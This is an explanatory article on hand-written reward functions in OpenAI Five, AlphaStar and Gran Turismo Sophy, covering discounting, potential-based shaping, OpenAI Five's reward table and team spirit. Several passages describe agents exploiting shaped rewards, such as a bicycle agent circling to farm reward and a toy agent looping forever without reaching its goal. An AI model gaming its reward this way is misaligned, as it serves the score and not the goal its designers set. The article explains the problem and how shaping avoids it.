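# Hand-Engineered Rewards in OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Gran Turismo Sophy

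## Why would a game-playing agent be rewarded for anything but winning?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score, or reward, for what happened, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher scores. Between 2018 and 2022, three large projects used it to train programs, or "agents", that played commercial video games at or above the level of expert humans. The AI company OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, Google's laboratory DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, and Sony's research arm, Sony AI, trained Gran Turismo Sophy to race in Gran Turismo Sport. All three games have a clear winner, so the obvious reward is a point for winning and zero or a negative score for losing. But all three teams also wrote extra rewards or penalties by hand, for things such as collecting gold, following a human player's opening,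 or leaving the track.

Game-playing agents are rewarded for things other than winning mostly because a match can last most of an hour, and the final result reveals little about what the agent did right in the third minute. Extra rewards give earlier feedback, but they can also lead the agent away from winning. Researchers have known since 1999 exactly which kinds of extra reward avoid this problem.

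### The three games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one "hero", a character with its own abilities, and each base contains a building called the ancient. The team that destroys the enemy's ancient wins. A game takes about 45 minutes, during which players gather gold, buy equipment and kill one another's heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI Five, after ten months of training, beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. They played a restricted version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. Days later OpenAI opened the agent to the public, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, 3,140 of which the human side abandoned.

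StarCraft II, from Blizzard Entertainment, usually pits one player against another. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, starts with a small base and a few workers, and builds an economy and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues put the length of a game at about ten minutes in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Some games last up to an hour, according to *AlphaStar*, DeepMind's January 2019 post introducing the agent. Later that year AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official online ladder. It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

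Gran Turismo Sport is a realistic racing simulator for the PlayStation 4. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent, Sophy, and its training. Winning a race means crossing the line first, although in Sophy's matches against humans each finishing position also earned points for a team of four. Gran Turismo's official record, *Race Together*, lists the races at four, six and seven laps, or roughly seven to 23 minutes each at Sophy's lap times. Four copies of Sophy lost the team contest to four top drivers in July 2021. An improved version won the rematch that October by 104 points to 52 and took first and second place in every race, according to Sony AI's *The race to turn a world class AI into a world champion*.

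### Policies, rewards and horizons

In each case, training produces a *policy*, a rule stored in a neural network for choosing an action from what the agent observes. OpenAI Five's policy took in the history of observations so far and gave a probability to each available action. There were typically between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions.

The *reward function* is the rule that gives the agent a number after each step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the long-run sum of those numbers, and nothing in the procedure checks whether they match what the designers intended. The *win condition*, the outcome the designers care about, affects training only to the extent that someone writes it into the reward function.

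The sum of rewards is usually discounted. If the next rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃, …, the agent learns to increase the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, which keeps the sum finite in a task that never ends. It also reduces noise, because a reward far in the future depends on thousands of later decisions as well as the present one.

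Since γ on its own is hard to picture, Berner and colleagues convert it into game time:

H = T / (1 − γ)

Here T is the game time that one step takes and H is the *horizon*, roughly the span over which future rewards still count. A reward's weight falls gradually with its distance in time, to about 37% at one horizon and about 14% at two.

An agent for a competitive game also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the agent plays against current and past copies of itself. DeepMind's second post titled *AlphaStar* (October 2019) traces self-play back to TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program of 1992, and describes its main weakness. An agent may keep improving against its current self while losing the ability to beat an earlier one, like a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Training against older copies helps. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training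 games against its latest version and 20% against past ones.

An agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing from the results if it loses every game, as a beginner would against a champion. Self-play solves this problem because an agent playing a copy of itself wins about half the time at any skill level. However, self-play does not solve the difficulty caused by the length of the game.

### A win 20,000 decisions away

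A reward given only for winning is called a *sparse reward* because it arrives just once, at the end of the game. It works less well the more decisions the agent has to make before then. Chess usually lasts about 80 moves and Go about 150. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute game took about 20,000 steps.

In one setting, Berner and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.9993, which they give as a horizon of 180 seconds. (The rounded γ gives 190.) At the first decision of the game, a win 20,000 decisions later is worth 0.9993^20,000, or about 0.0000008, of its full value. With γ = 0.99996, a horizon of about an hour, the same win is worth about 45%.

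| Time until the reward arrives | Share of value kept, γ = 0.9993 | Share of value kept, γ = 0.99996 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (75 steps) | 95% | 99.7% |
| 3 minutes (1,350 steps) | 39% | 95% |
| 10 minutes (4,500 steps) | 4% | 84% |
| Whole game (20,000 steps) | 0.00008% | 45% |

With the 180-second horizon, a reward of 0.01 ten seconds into the game counts, at the start, more than ten thousand times as much as a reward of 1 for the eventual win. An agent trained only on wins with this horizon could learn to finish off a game that was nearly over, but it would get almost no guidance about the opening.

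Berner and colleagues used the long horizon in an experiment that rewarded only the result. DeepMind's team went further with AlphaStar and did not discount the outcome reward, which was −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

A longer horizon carries the result back to the early decisions but doesn't sort them into good and bad. Five heroes making 20,000 decisions each make 100,000 choices in total, and the game returns a single win or loss for all of them. A clever rescue in the fourth minute of a lost match gets the same −1 as the blunder that lost it. Good choices turn up slightly more often in wins, so averaging over enough games distinguishes them from bad ones, but this can take a very large number of games. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is the *credit assignment* problem, and Berner and colleagues give it as their reason for using a more detailed reward.

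An agent rewarded only for winning may also struggle to find a winning strategy. AlphaStar had up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of actions before it learned whether it had won. DeepMind's team judged that even strong self-play would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge, which they took from records of human games.

Racing is easier in one respect. Sophy made ten decisions a second, so a race still took between 4,000 and 14,000 decisions, but how fast the car is getting round the track is a good running measure of how well it is doing. Wurman and colleagues rewarded that progress to give the agent quick feedback for driving fast and staying on the road. Racing is harder in another respect, because the designers wanted more than a first-place finish. A driver can win by shoving a rival into the barrier. Human referees,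 called stewards, punish such driving, but a reward for the result alone would give the agent no direct reason to avoid it.

### How an extra reward goes wrong

*Shaped reward*, or dense reward, is frequent reward for intermediate events, added to speed up learning. It works because the reward arrives within seconds of the action that earned it, but it goes wrong when the agent can collect the extra reward without getting closer to the goal.

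In a classic case from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away, so it rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, quotes their admission that their reward function had encouraged the circling. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a soccer robot. If the robot is rewarded for getting the ball, the accumulated reward for touching it can outweigh the reward for scoring.

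Two states are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between places A and B, and can also step from B to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the task, and nothing else earns a reward. Because B is closer to the goal, a designer adds a bonus of 1 for every move from A to B. Let the discount factor γ be 0.99.

An agent that starts at A and goes straight to the goal collects 1 on the first step and 10 × 0.99 on the second, for a total of 10.9. If it instead shuttles between A and B forever, it collects 1, then 0, then 0.98, then 0, and so on. These rewards add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99²), or about 50, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

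Whether the agent exploits the loop depends on the size of the bonus. If the bonus is cut to 0.1, the loop is worth about 5 and the direct route is worth 10, so the agent goes to the goal as intended. A shaped reward with a loophole can therefore be harmless if its weight is small enough relative to the rewards for the agent's other options. The safe weight is easy to work out in a two-state world (it is about 0.2), but nobody can work it out for Dota 2.

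### Bonuses that cannot be farmed

The remedy is to charge the agent for going back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out exactly how much. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. It can be any number at all, though a useful one reflects how promising the state is. Then, whenever action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, add this to the ordinary reward:

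F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let B have potential 1 and let A and the goal have potential 0. Moving from A to B now earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Moving back earns −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it happens one step later, so the round trip nets zero. Going straight to the goal earns 0.99 on the first step and 0.99 × (10 − 1) = 8.91 on the second. The total is 9.9, the same as the goal was worth from A without a bonus.

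The same cancellation happens in any task. Over a whole game, the potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, with matching discounts, so the two terms cancel. This leaves only the potential of the starting state, which is subtracted, and the potential of the final state, which the designer sets to zero. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the same policy remains best.

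Klassen's slides give the formal proof in terms of action values. Q*(s, a) is the discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays perfectly from then on. Potential-based shaping turns Q*(s, a) into Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank. The identity also holds for imperfect policies, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is nearly optimal under the original one, which matters in practice because no one trains a Dota 2 agent to perfection.

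Ng and colleagues proved a converse too. Apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive linear transformation, this is the only change to the reward function that is safe in every task; any other may make an inferior policy come out on top, unless the designer knows something more about the task in question. (The bonus of 0.1 did no harm, but only the arithmetic for that particular world could show it.)

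By the theorem, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but whether the agent finds that policy sooner depends on the choice of Φ. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under perfect play. As Klassen points out, the remaining optimal value of every state would then be zero, so the agent would have almost nothing left to learn about the distant future. But a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. In practice, designers use estimates, such as the distance to a goal or the number of subgoals completed. Ng and colleagues found that potentials built from such estimates could cut learning time substantially.

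In practice, robotics engineers have mostly used ordinary shaping, without the potential, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. Berner and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's reward as "modeled loosely" on potential-based shaping and add that the guarantees do not apply to it. One reason is that a hero earned reward for each unit of gold it gained and kept that reward when it lost the gold.

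## What was OpenAI Five rewarded for?

Berner and colleagues publish the whole reward function in an appendix. It assigns fixed weights to 21 events or quantities, including winning, and has three rules that adjust the rewards before the agent learns from them. The team chose the other 20 using its knowledge of the game. The June 2018 post that introduced the agent describes them as mostly figures that human players watch to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills, deaths and last hits (OpenAI, 2018).

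The list uses several terms from the game. Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases and are guarded by towers. Small computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march down each lane. A hero earns gold by landing the killing blow on an enemy creep, which is called a *last hit*. A hero can also *deny* a friendly creep by killing it, so that the enemy gains less from its death. Heroes grow stronger as they gain experience, and they use mana to cast spells. A courier carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. A team that kills Roshan, the most powerful neutral monster on the map, gets the Aegis, an item that brings its holder back to life once.

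| Group | Event | Weight | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Resources | Gaining a point of experience | 0.002 | Solo |
| | Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | Solo |
| | Spending a unit of gold on items without using the courier | 0.0006 | Solo |
| Health and mana | Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum (on a curve) | 2 | Solo |
| | Change in mana, as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Solo |
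| Fights | Dying | −1 | Solo |
| | Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| | Last hit | −0.16 | Solo |
| | Deny | 0.15 | Solo |
| | Losing the courier | −2 | Team |
| | Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Team |
| Buildings | Tier 1 tower (the outermost) | 2.25 | Team |
| | Tier 2 tower | 3 | Team |
| | Tier 3 tower | 4.5 | Team |
| | Tier 4 tower (beside the ancient) | 2.25 | Team |
| | Shrine (a healing building) | 2.25 | Team |
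| | Barracks | 6 | Team |
| | Change in the ancient's health, as a fraction of the maximum | 5 | Team |
| | Unlocking mega creeps (stronger creeps, for destroying every enemy barracks) | 4 | Team |
| Lane penalty | Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | Solo |

A "Solo" reward goes only to the hero who took the action. A "Team" reward goes in full to all five heroes, so it adds five times as much to the team's combined reward as a Solo reward of the same weight. Winning has a Team weight of 5, which adds 25 to the combined reward, as much as gaining about 4,200 gold.

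Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. The training code divides rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so doubling every weight would leave training essentially unchanged.

Other rewards can match or exceed the one for winning. A barracks has a higher weight than the win, and the Aegis has the same weight. The three towers and two barracks of a single lane add up to 21.75. A hero gets as much for collecting 833 gold as for winning the game. A hero also loses 5 for spending 33 seconds in the wrong lane. This lane penalty applied only in training games, where the code assigned each hero to a random subset of lanes and, in the 2018 version, lifted the restriction at a random time. All of these comparisons hold only at the very start of a game, because as the game goes on the code scales down every reward except the one for winning.

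### Why a kill has a negative weight

The reward table gives a hero −0.6 for killing an enemy hero, even though kills are a large part of playing Dota 2 well. A kill also brings in gold and experience, and the agent already gets a reward for each unit of both. Berner and colleagues judged the resulting total too high and used the negative weight to reduce it.

The game's own rules show how much a kill could bring in. OpenAI Five moved to version 7.20 of Dota 2 in December 2018. According to Esports Tales' *Dota 2 7.20 update*, that version gave each killer this much experience:

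(40 + 0.14 × the victim's experience) / number of killers

A hero who single-handedly kills a victim with 5,000 experience points gains 740 points, worth 740 × 0.002 = 1.48 in reward. That is more than twice the penalty for the kill, even without any gold. If the victim has only 500 points, the killer gains 110, worth 0.22, and also needs 63 gold to come out ahead. Killing several heroes in a row earns a bonus of 200 to 1,250 experience points, worth between 0.4 and 2.5.

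Similarly, a penalty of 0.16 for each last hit weakened the agent's incentive to take last hits but did not remove it. Berner and colleagues report that the penalty lowers the total reward for a last hit to about 0.4, which implies that gold and experience contributed about 0.56.

A deny, by contrast, has a positive weight of 0.15. Much of its value lies in what the opponent fails to collect, which the denier's own gold and experience barely reflect. ESPN's *Patch 7.20 brings a ton of gameplay changes to Dota 2* explains that a deny used to give the denier 20% of the creep's experience and that version 7.20 replaced this with 20% of its gold. Since gold has three times the weight of experience, a patch like this could change what a deny was worth to the agent even if the deny's own weight stayed the same.

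Because of these corrections, individual rows of the table are a poor guide to what the agent was trained to do. The effective reward for an event is the sum of all the rows it triggers, and some of those amounts depend on rules set by Valve, the game's publisher.

### Health, mana and buildings

The health reward follows a curve. If x is a hero's health as a fraction of its maximum, the code assigns it the value

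h(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and the hero's reward is 2 times the change in h.

| Health | h(x) | 2 × h(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 2 |
| Three-quarters | 0.873 | 1.75 |
| Half | 0.719 | 1.44 |
| One quarter | 0.467 | 0.93 |
| Dead | 0 | 0 |

A hero loses 0.56 in reward when it drops from full health to half, and another 1.44 when it loses the other half. The penalty per point of health is five times as large near death as at full health. This fits the game, where a wounded hero can still fight at full strength and the last few points of health decide whether it survives. Dying subtracts another 1, so a hero that goes from full health to dead loses 3 in total. Berner and colleagues set this health curve once and never tuned it.

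The reward for mana is linear. A spell that uses 40% of a hero's mana immediately lowers the agent's reward by 0.3, and the agent regains this as the hero's mana regenerates. This gives the agent a small incentive not to waste spells, but the reward from a useful spell's damage or gold can easily outweigh it.

For towers, shrines and barracks, the code gives two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the last third when it collapses. A tier 2 tower has a weight of 3, so the agent receives 2 as the tower is damaged and 1 when it falls. If the agent takes off half the tower's health and then retreats, it receives 1. The gradual part gives the agent feedback within seconds of each blow, long before it has learned to finish off a tower. The lump at the end favours finishing one tower over damaging several, which makes sense because a nearly destroyed tower shoots as hard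 as an intact one.

The ancient has a separate arrangement. Its 5 points depend only on its health, and the reward for winning arrives when it falls.

### Subtracting the enemy's reward

Both teams in a self-play game receive rewards. If gold simply earned a reward, the two teams could do well by leaving each other alone and collecting gold, since neither would lose anything when the other succeeded. OpenAI calls these "positive-sum situations" and made the first adjustment to avoid them, subtracting the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward.

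If all ten heroes collect 1,000 gold, each receives a reward of 6, but subtracting the enemies' average of 6 leaves every hero with zero. A hero's net reward is positive only when its own reward exceeds the enemies' average. So 833 gold is worth as much as a win only if the enemies gain nothing in the meantime.

The subtraction also creates penalties that don't appear in the table. For example, when one team earns 3 per hero for destroying a tower, each defender's reward falls by 3. Likewise, each hero on the losing team receives −5 for the loss, so the gap between winning and losing is 10 per hero.

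Solo rewards affect each opponent less because they are averaged over the team's five heroes. Suppose a hero dies from full health and loses 3. Its team's average reward falls by 3/5, so each of the five opponents gains 0.6. In this case, the killer's gain cancels the 0.6 penalty for killing a hero, and the killer keeps the gold and experience rewards. Its four teammates also gain 0.6 each, wherever they are on the map.

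With this adjustment, every reward adds up to zero across all ten heroes. The designers wanted this because Dota 2 is itself zero-sum, since only one team can win. But the adjustment does not remove rewards for advantages that don't help a team win. For example, a team that finds a way to collect gold faster than its opponents still earns reward for it, even if the gold is of no use.

### Rewards that shrink as the game goes on

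Heroes become far more powerful during a game. A hero that struggles to kill one creep in the opening minutes can later kill a whole group with a single stroke. Late play therefore generates much more gold, experience and damage, and Berner and colleagues found that without a correction, training would concentrate on the end of the game and neglect the beginning. Their second adjustment multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by

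0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor falls by 40% every ten minutes. If a hero's earnings grow by two-thirds every ten minutes, the two effects cancel and its rewards keep the same size throughout the game.

| Minute | Factor | 1,000 gold | Tier 2 tower | Death from full health | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 5 |
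| 20 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 1.08 | −1.08 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.216 | 1.30 | 0.65 | −0.65 | 5 |
| 45 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 5 |

The reward for winning stays the same size, so it counts for more relative to the other rewards as the game goes on. By minute 45, the length of a typical game, the other rewards are worth a tenth of their original value. A hero would then need about 8,300 gold to match the reward for a win, up from 833 at the start. The factor depends on game time and resets to 1 each game, so it does not shrink the other rewards over the course of training.

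The factor also makes stalling less attractive, although Berner and colleagues do not give this as a reason for it. Suppose that at minute 30 a team is strong enough to win, and each of its heroes is gaining 100 gold a minute more than the enemies' average. Without the factor, that lead earns 0.6 a minute. By the end of training, OpenAI Five had a horizon of 840 seconds, or 14 minutes, so keeping up the lead indefinitely would be worth 0.6 × 14 = 8.4. Winning at once is worth 5, so the team would do better to drag the game out. With the factor, the same lead is worth only about 1.1, so winning at once is better.

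The shrinking rewards also encourage the agent to attack early, whether or not early attacks win games. A tier 2 tower is worth 1.39 to each attacker at minute 15 and 1.08 at minute 20.

### A tower falls at minute 20

Suppose a team destroys an undamaged tier 2 tower in a quick attack around minute 20. The table lists the tower as a Team reward with a weight of 3, so each of the five attackers earns a total of 2 as the tower loses health and 1 more when it falls.

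At minute 20 the time factor is 0.36, which reduces the 2 to 0.72 and the 1 to 0.36, for a total of 1.08 per attacker. The defenders have earned nothing from the tower, so nothing is subtracted from the attackers' 1.08. The attackers' average is subtracted from each defender's reward, leaving −1.08. The attacking team gains 5.4 in total, and the defending team loses the same amount. Any gold awarded for the tower earns a separate reward of 0.006 × 0.36 = 0.00216 per unit.

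Suppose that one attacker starts the assault at full health and dies during it. If we ignore the gold and experience the enemy gains from the kill, the hero loses 3 × 0.36 = 1.08, which cancels its whole reward for the tower. The team still gains 4.32, because it earns 5.4 for the tower and loses 1.08 for the death. The third adjustment, *team spirit*, determines how much the team's result counts for each hero by replacing part of the hero's own reward with the team's average.

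### How close is this to potential-based shaping?

Under potential-based shaping, an agent that is rewarded for reaching a promising state loses that reward when it leaves the state. Some of OpenAI Five's rewards follow this pattern much more closely than others.

The rewards for health and mana come closest to being potential-based. A hero that loses half its health and then recovers it loses 0.56 in reward and then gains 0.56. Ignoring the time and discount factors, the hero earns no net reward by repeating this cycle. For health, 2 × h(x) acts as the potential.

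Gold is different, because OpenAI Five kept its reward for collecting gold even when it later lost or spent that gold. If a hero collected 100 gold and lost it by dying, OpenAI Five kept the 0.6 reward, whereas a potential based on the gold held would have given 0.6 and then subtracted it. OpenAI Five even earned a little more reward if it shopped without the courier. A potential based on net worth, counting gold and items together, would not have changed with ordinary purchases but would still have fallen when a hero lost gold by dying.

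Experience and buildings fall in between. A hero's experience never goes down and a destroyed tower does not come back, so the agent can't collect these rewards repeatedly. But according to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in 2025, the guarantee also requires subtracting the potential of the last state from the agent's reward when the game ends. OpenAI Five's reward has no such subtraction, so a team keeps all the reward it received for towers and barracks.

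This can change a team's decision. At minute 30, for example, a team might be able to destroy the ancient immediately or spend one more minute destroying a barracks first. The barracks is worth 6 × 0.216 = 1.3 to each hero. With a 14-minute horizon, a minute's delay lowers the value of the win and of the damage to the ancient by about 0.5. If the delay carries no risk, the team gets more reward by destroying the barracks first. Under true potential-based shaping, the barracks would add nothing to the total, so the team would destroy the ancient immediately.

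No matching penalty offsets the rewards for last hits, denies and the Aegis. Roshan reappears about ten minutes after his death, and a team can collect the 5 points for the Aegis again. The lane penalty, which was meant to change the agent's behavior, is even less like a potential, because it penalizes a hero for every second spent in the wrong lane, while a potential adds or subtracts reward only when the agent moves between states.

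If each hero's extra reward came from a potential, subtracting the enemies' average from it would leave a reward that also came from a potential.

Because of the time factor, however, even the health rewards don't fully cancel when a hero returns to its earlier health. Suppose a hero heals from half health to full at minute 10 and drops back to half at minute 12. It gains 0.5625 × 0.6 = 0.338 for healing and loses 0.5625 × 0.542 = 0.305 for the damage, for a net reward of 0.033. If it takes the damage first and heals two minutes later, the net reward is −0.033.

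A potential may change over time without causing this problem. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee survives as long as each state's potential is the one in force when the agent visits it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times of arrival in the old state s and the new state s′. The potential does not even have to converge. If a health potential shrinks as the game goes on, meeting this condition requires deducting the shrinkage from the hero's reward as well. Ignoring discounting, a hero at half health both at the start of minute 10 and at the end of minute 12 would then lose 0.084 whether it healed and then took damage, took damage and then healed, or stayed at half health throughout. The loss therefore could not affect the hero's choices.

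OpenAI Five's formula applies a single factor to the whole change in health. Writing w for the time factor at the old state and w′ for the time factor at the new one, the published reward and the version that satisfies the theorem are:

- published: w × (Φ(s′) − Φ(s))
- with the guarantee: γ × w′ × Φ(s′) − w × Φ(s)

The published health reward equals a harmless potential-based reward plus (w − γw′) × Φ(s′), a small bonus at every step that is larger when the hero is healthier. At the start of a game, a hero at full health earns a bonus of about three-quarters of a point per minute with the 180-second horizon, and about a quarter of a point per minute with the 840-second horizon. Good health is usually worth having, so the bonus may do little harm, but it gives a hero some reason to stay out of a fight that its team needs to win.

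Even if a reward function met the condition exactly, the guarantee would be weaker in Dota 2 than in a single-agent task, because the best way to play depends on what the other heroes do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that with several learners, potential-based shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. But a game can have many equilibria, and shaping affects what the agents try while they learn, so they may settle into a different equilibrium than they would have without it.

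## How did OpenAI Five share rewards among five teammates?

Team spirit, the third adjustment to OpenAI Five's rewards, uses a single number, τ (tau), to set the balance between each hero's own rewards and a reward pooled across all five. A hero that dies while holding off the enemy loses reward, even if its death lets four teammates escape, so heroes that learned only from their own rewards would learn to avoid such sacrifices. If they learned only from the pooled reward, each would also receive credit and blame for things its teammates did.

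Let ρᵢ be the reward that hero i has earned, and let ρ̄ be the average of that reward over the five heroes of its team. Berner and colleagues give the hero's final reward as

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and when it is 1, all five receive the team average. Team spirit affects only training, since the trained agent plays matches without computing rewards.

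Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and the other four earn nothing, so the team average is 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each teammate receives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

| Team spirit | Hero that earned 1 | Each teammate | Teammate's gain that justifies giving up 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No gain is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
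| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The five rewards add up to 1 in every row. Team spirit redistributes reward among teammates without changing the total, so it doesn't change the team average or the amount that the code subtracts from the opponents' rewards.

The last column is the second column divided by the third. At τ = 0.3, a hero that gives up a reward of 1 loses 0.76 and gets back 0.06 for each point that a teammate gains, so it gains overall only if the teammate gains more than 12.7. At the start of a game, a hero that dies from full health loses 3. Leaving aside the gold and experience that the enemy collects, a hero that dies to save three teammates from the same loss gives up 3 so that they can keep 9, three times as much. The hero then gains overall at τ = 0.8 but not at τ = 0.3. If it dies to save two teammates, it gains overall at τ = 1 but not at τ = 0.8.

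Raising team spirit (τ) makes gold worth less to a hero relative to winning, even though the weights in the reward table stay the same. Every hero already receives the full reward for a win, so averaging doesn't change it, but averaging shrinks a hero's share of the reward for its own gold. At the start of a game, the amount of gold a hero must earn to match the reward for a win rises from 833 at τ = 0 to about 1,100 at 0.3, 2,300 at 0.8 and 4,200 at 1. Towers, barracks and the Aegis also reward the whole team, so raising team spirit increases their value relative to gold too.

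### Clear signals or shared aims

Selfish rewards can make teammates compete with each other. Suppose two heroes are standing next to a dying creep, and the last hit is worth about 0.4 to whichever of them lands it. The team's total is the same either way, but a hero gets (1 − τ) × 0.4 more by taking the last hit than by leaving it to its teammate. That difference is 0.4 at τ = 0, 0.08 at τ = 0.8 and zero at τ = 1. Good human teams leave much of the gold to the heroes that can do most with it, which a selfish hero has no immediate reason to do. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes as training went on. Many other things changed over the same months, so team spirit may explain little of the shift.

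Berner and colleagues wanted to end up at τ = 1 because they cared about the success of the whole team. They started lower because sharing rewards adds noise. A hero learning to aim a spell needs to find out whether the spell worked, but a shared reward also reflects whatever its four teammates were doing at the time.

A simplified calculation shows how large this effect could be. Assume that the five heroes' rewards vary by chance, independently and by the same amount. If a hero keeps a share s of its own reward and receives a share t of each teammate's, the amount of experience it needs to detect the effect of its own action grows in proportion to

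1 + 4(t/s)²

Compared with fully selfish rewards, a hero needs about 2% more experience at τ = 0.3, 11% more at 0.5 and 79% more at 0.8. At τ = 1 it needs five times as much. Moderate sharing therefore requires little extra experience, and most of the increase comes between τ = 0.8 and τ = 1. The factor of five at τ = 1 equals the number of heroes. This agrees with a more general derivation in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which the variance of each training update grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In a real game, what happens to one hero affects the others, especially in large fights, so the true figures will differ.

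Developers at the game company Ubisoft met the same problem when they trained agents for Roller Champions, a team sport on roller skates, and gave the whole team the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes the agents as prone to "superstition", because they received rewards and penalties for other players' actions that did not directly affect them. The developers responded by using larger batches, so that each update averaged over more experience. OpenAI Five used batches of one to three million time steps, which must have made shared rewards easier to learn from than in a smaller project.

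### How team spirit rose during training

Two published schedules for OpenAI Five's team spirit start at different values. OpenAI's June 2018 post says the team raised it from 0 to 1 over training, while the later paper gives a schedule from 0.3 to 1.0. The two probably refer to different training runs, since the post describes the system as of 6 June 2018, and the run that later beat Team OG began on 30 June.

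In 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Rerun's team spirit also started at 0.3. OpenAI began raising it on day 13, reached 0.8 over a day or two, and left it there. They had planned to raise it to 1.0 later, but Rerun caught up with OpenAI Five before then. Rerun eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

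Full sharing was therefore not necessary to beat the agent that had beaten the world champions. This does not show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because Rerun was also trained without the ten months of changes to the game, the network and the training settings. Berner and colleagues suspect that continuing to train one agent through all those changes made the original weaker.

The team also tried drawing a random team spirit for each game early on, and soon gave it up.

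### What the ablation measured

Berner and colleagues tested the early part of the schedule with an *ablation*, an experiment that changes one component to see what it contributes. They trained agents with different fixed values of team spirit and compared how quickly each reached a given level of skill. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system that turns game results into a single number. On their scale, an agent that acts at random rates 0, a simple scripted bot about 105, and the version that beat Team OG 254. An advantage of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games.

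Below a rating of 125, the agent with τ = 0 learned fastest. Agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the agent with 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest. This fits the simplified calculation above, in which a team spirit of 0.5 adds little noise. An agent that can barely fight gains little from cooperation, but once its heroes are competent, even a small benefit from working together would outweigh an 11% penalty.

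The experiment stopped far short of expert play. Berner and colleagues "hypothesize" that a team spirit of 1.0 will be best later in training, because it is the reward they care about, but they report no experiment that compares 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 at high skill. Rerun already had a rating of 210 when its team spirit started to rise, so the experiment did not cover the skill levels at which the researchers used high values. The experiment also suggests that Rerun could have moved to 0.5 much sooner than it did, and the researchers called the schedule "far from optimized".

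The paper's early-training experiments also used batches one-eighth the size of Rerun's. Smaller batches average out less of the noise from teammates, so high team spirit may have looked worse in these experiments than it would have in the full run. Four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, and the team could not repeat every experiment, so small differences between settings are weak evidence.

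### The Divine Rapier

The Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon in Dota 2, caused problems for Rerun but not for the original agent. Heroes keep their other items when they die, but they drop the Rapier, and either team can pick it up.

Rerun trained with every item available from the start. When its heroes began using the Rapier, their reward per game and TrueSkill rating fell. The team repeated the experiment without the Rapier for sale, and the rating kept improving.

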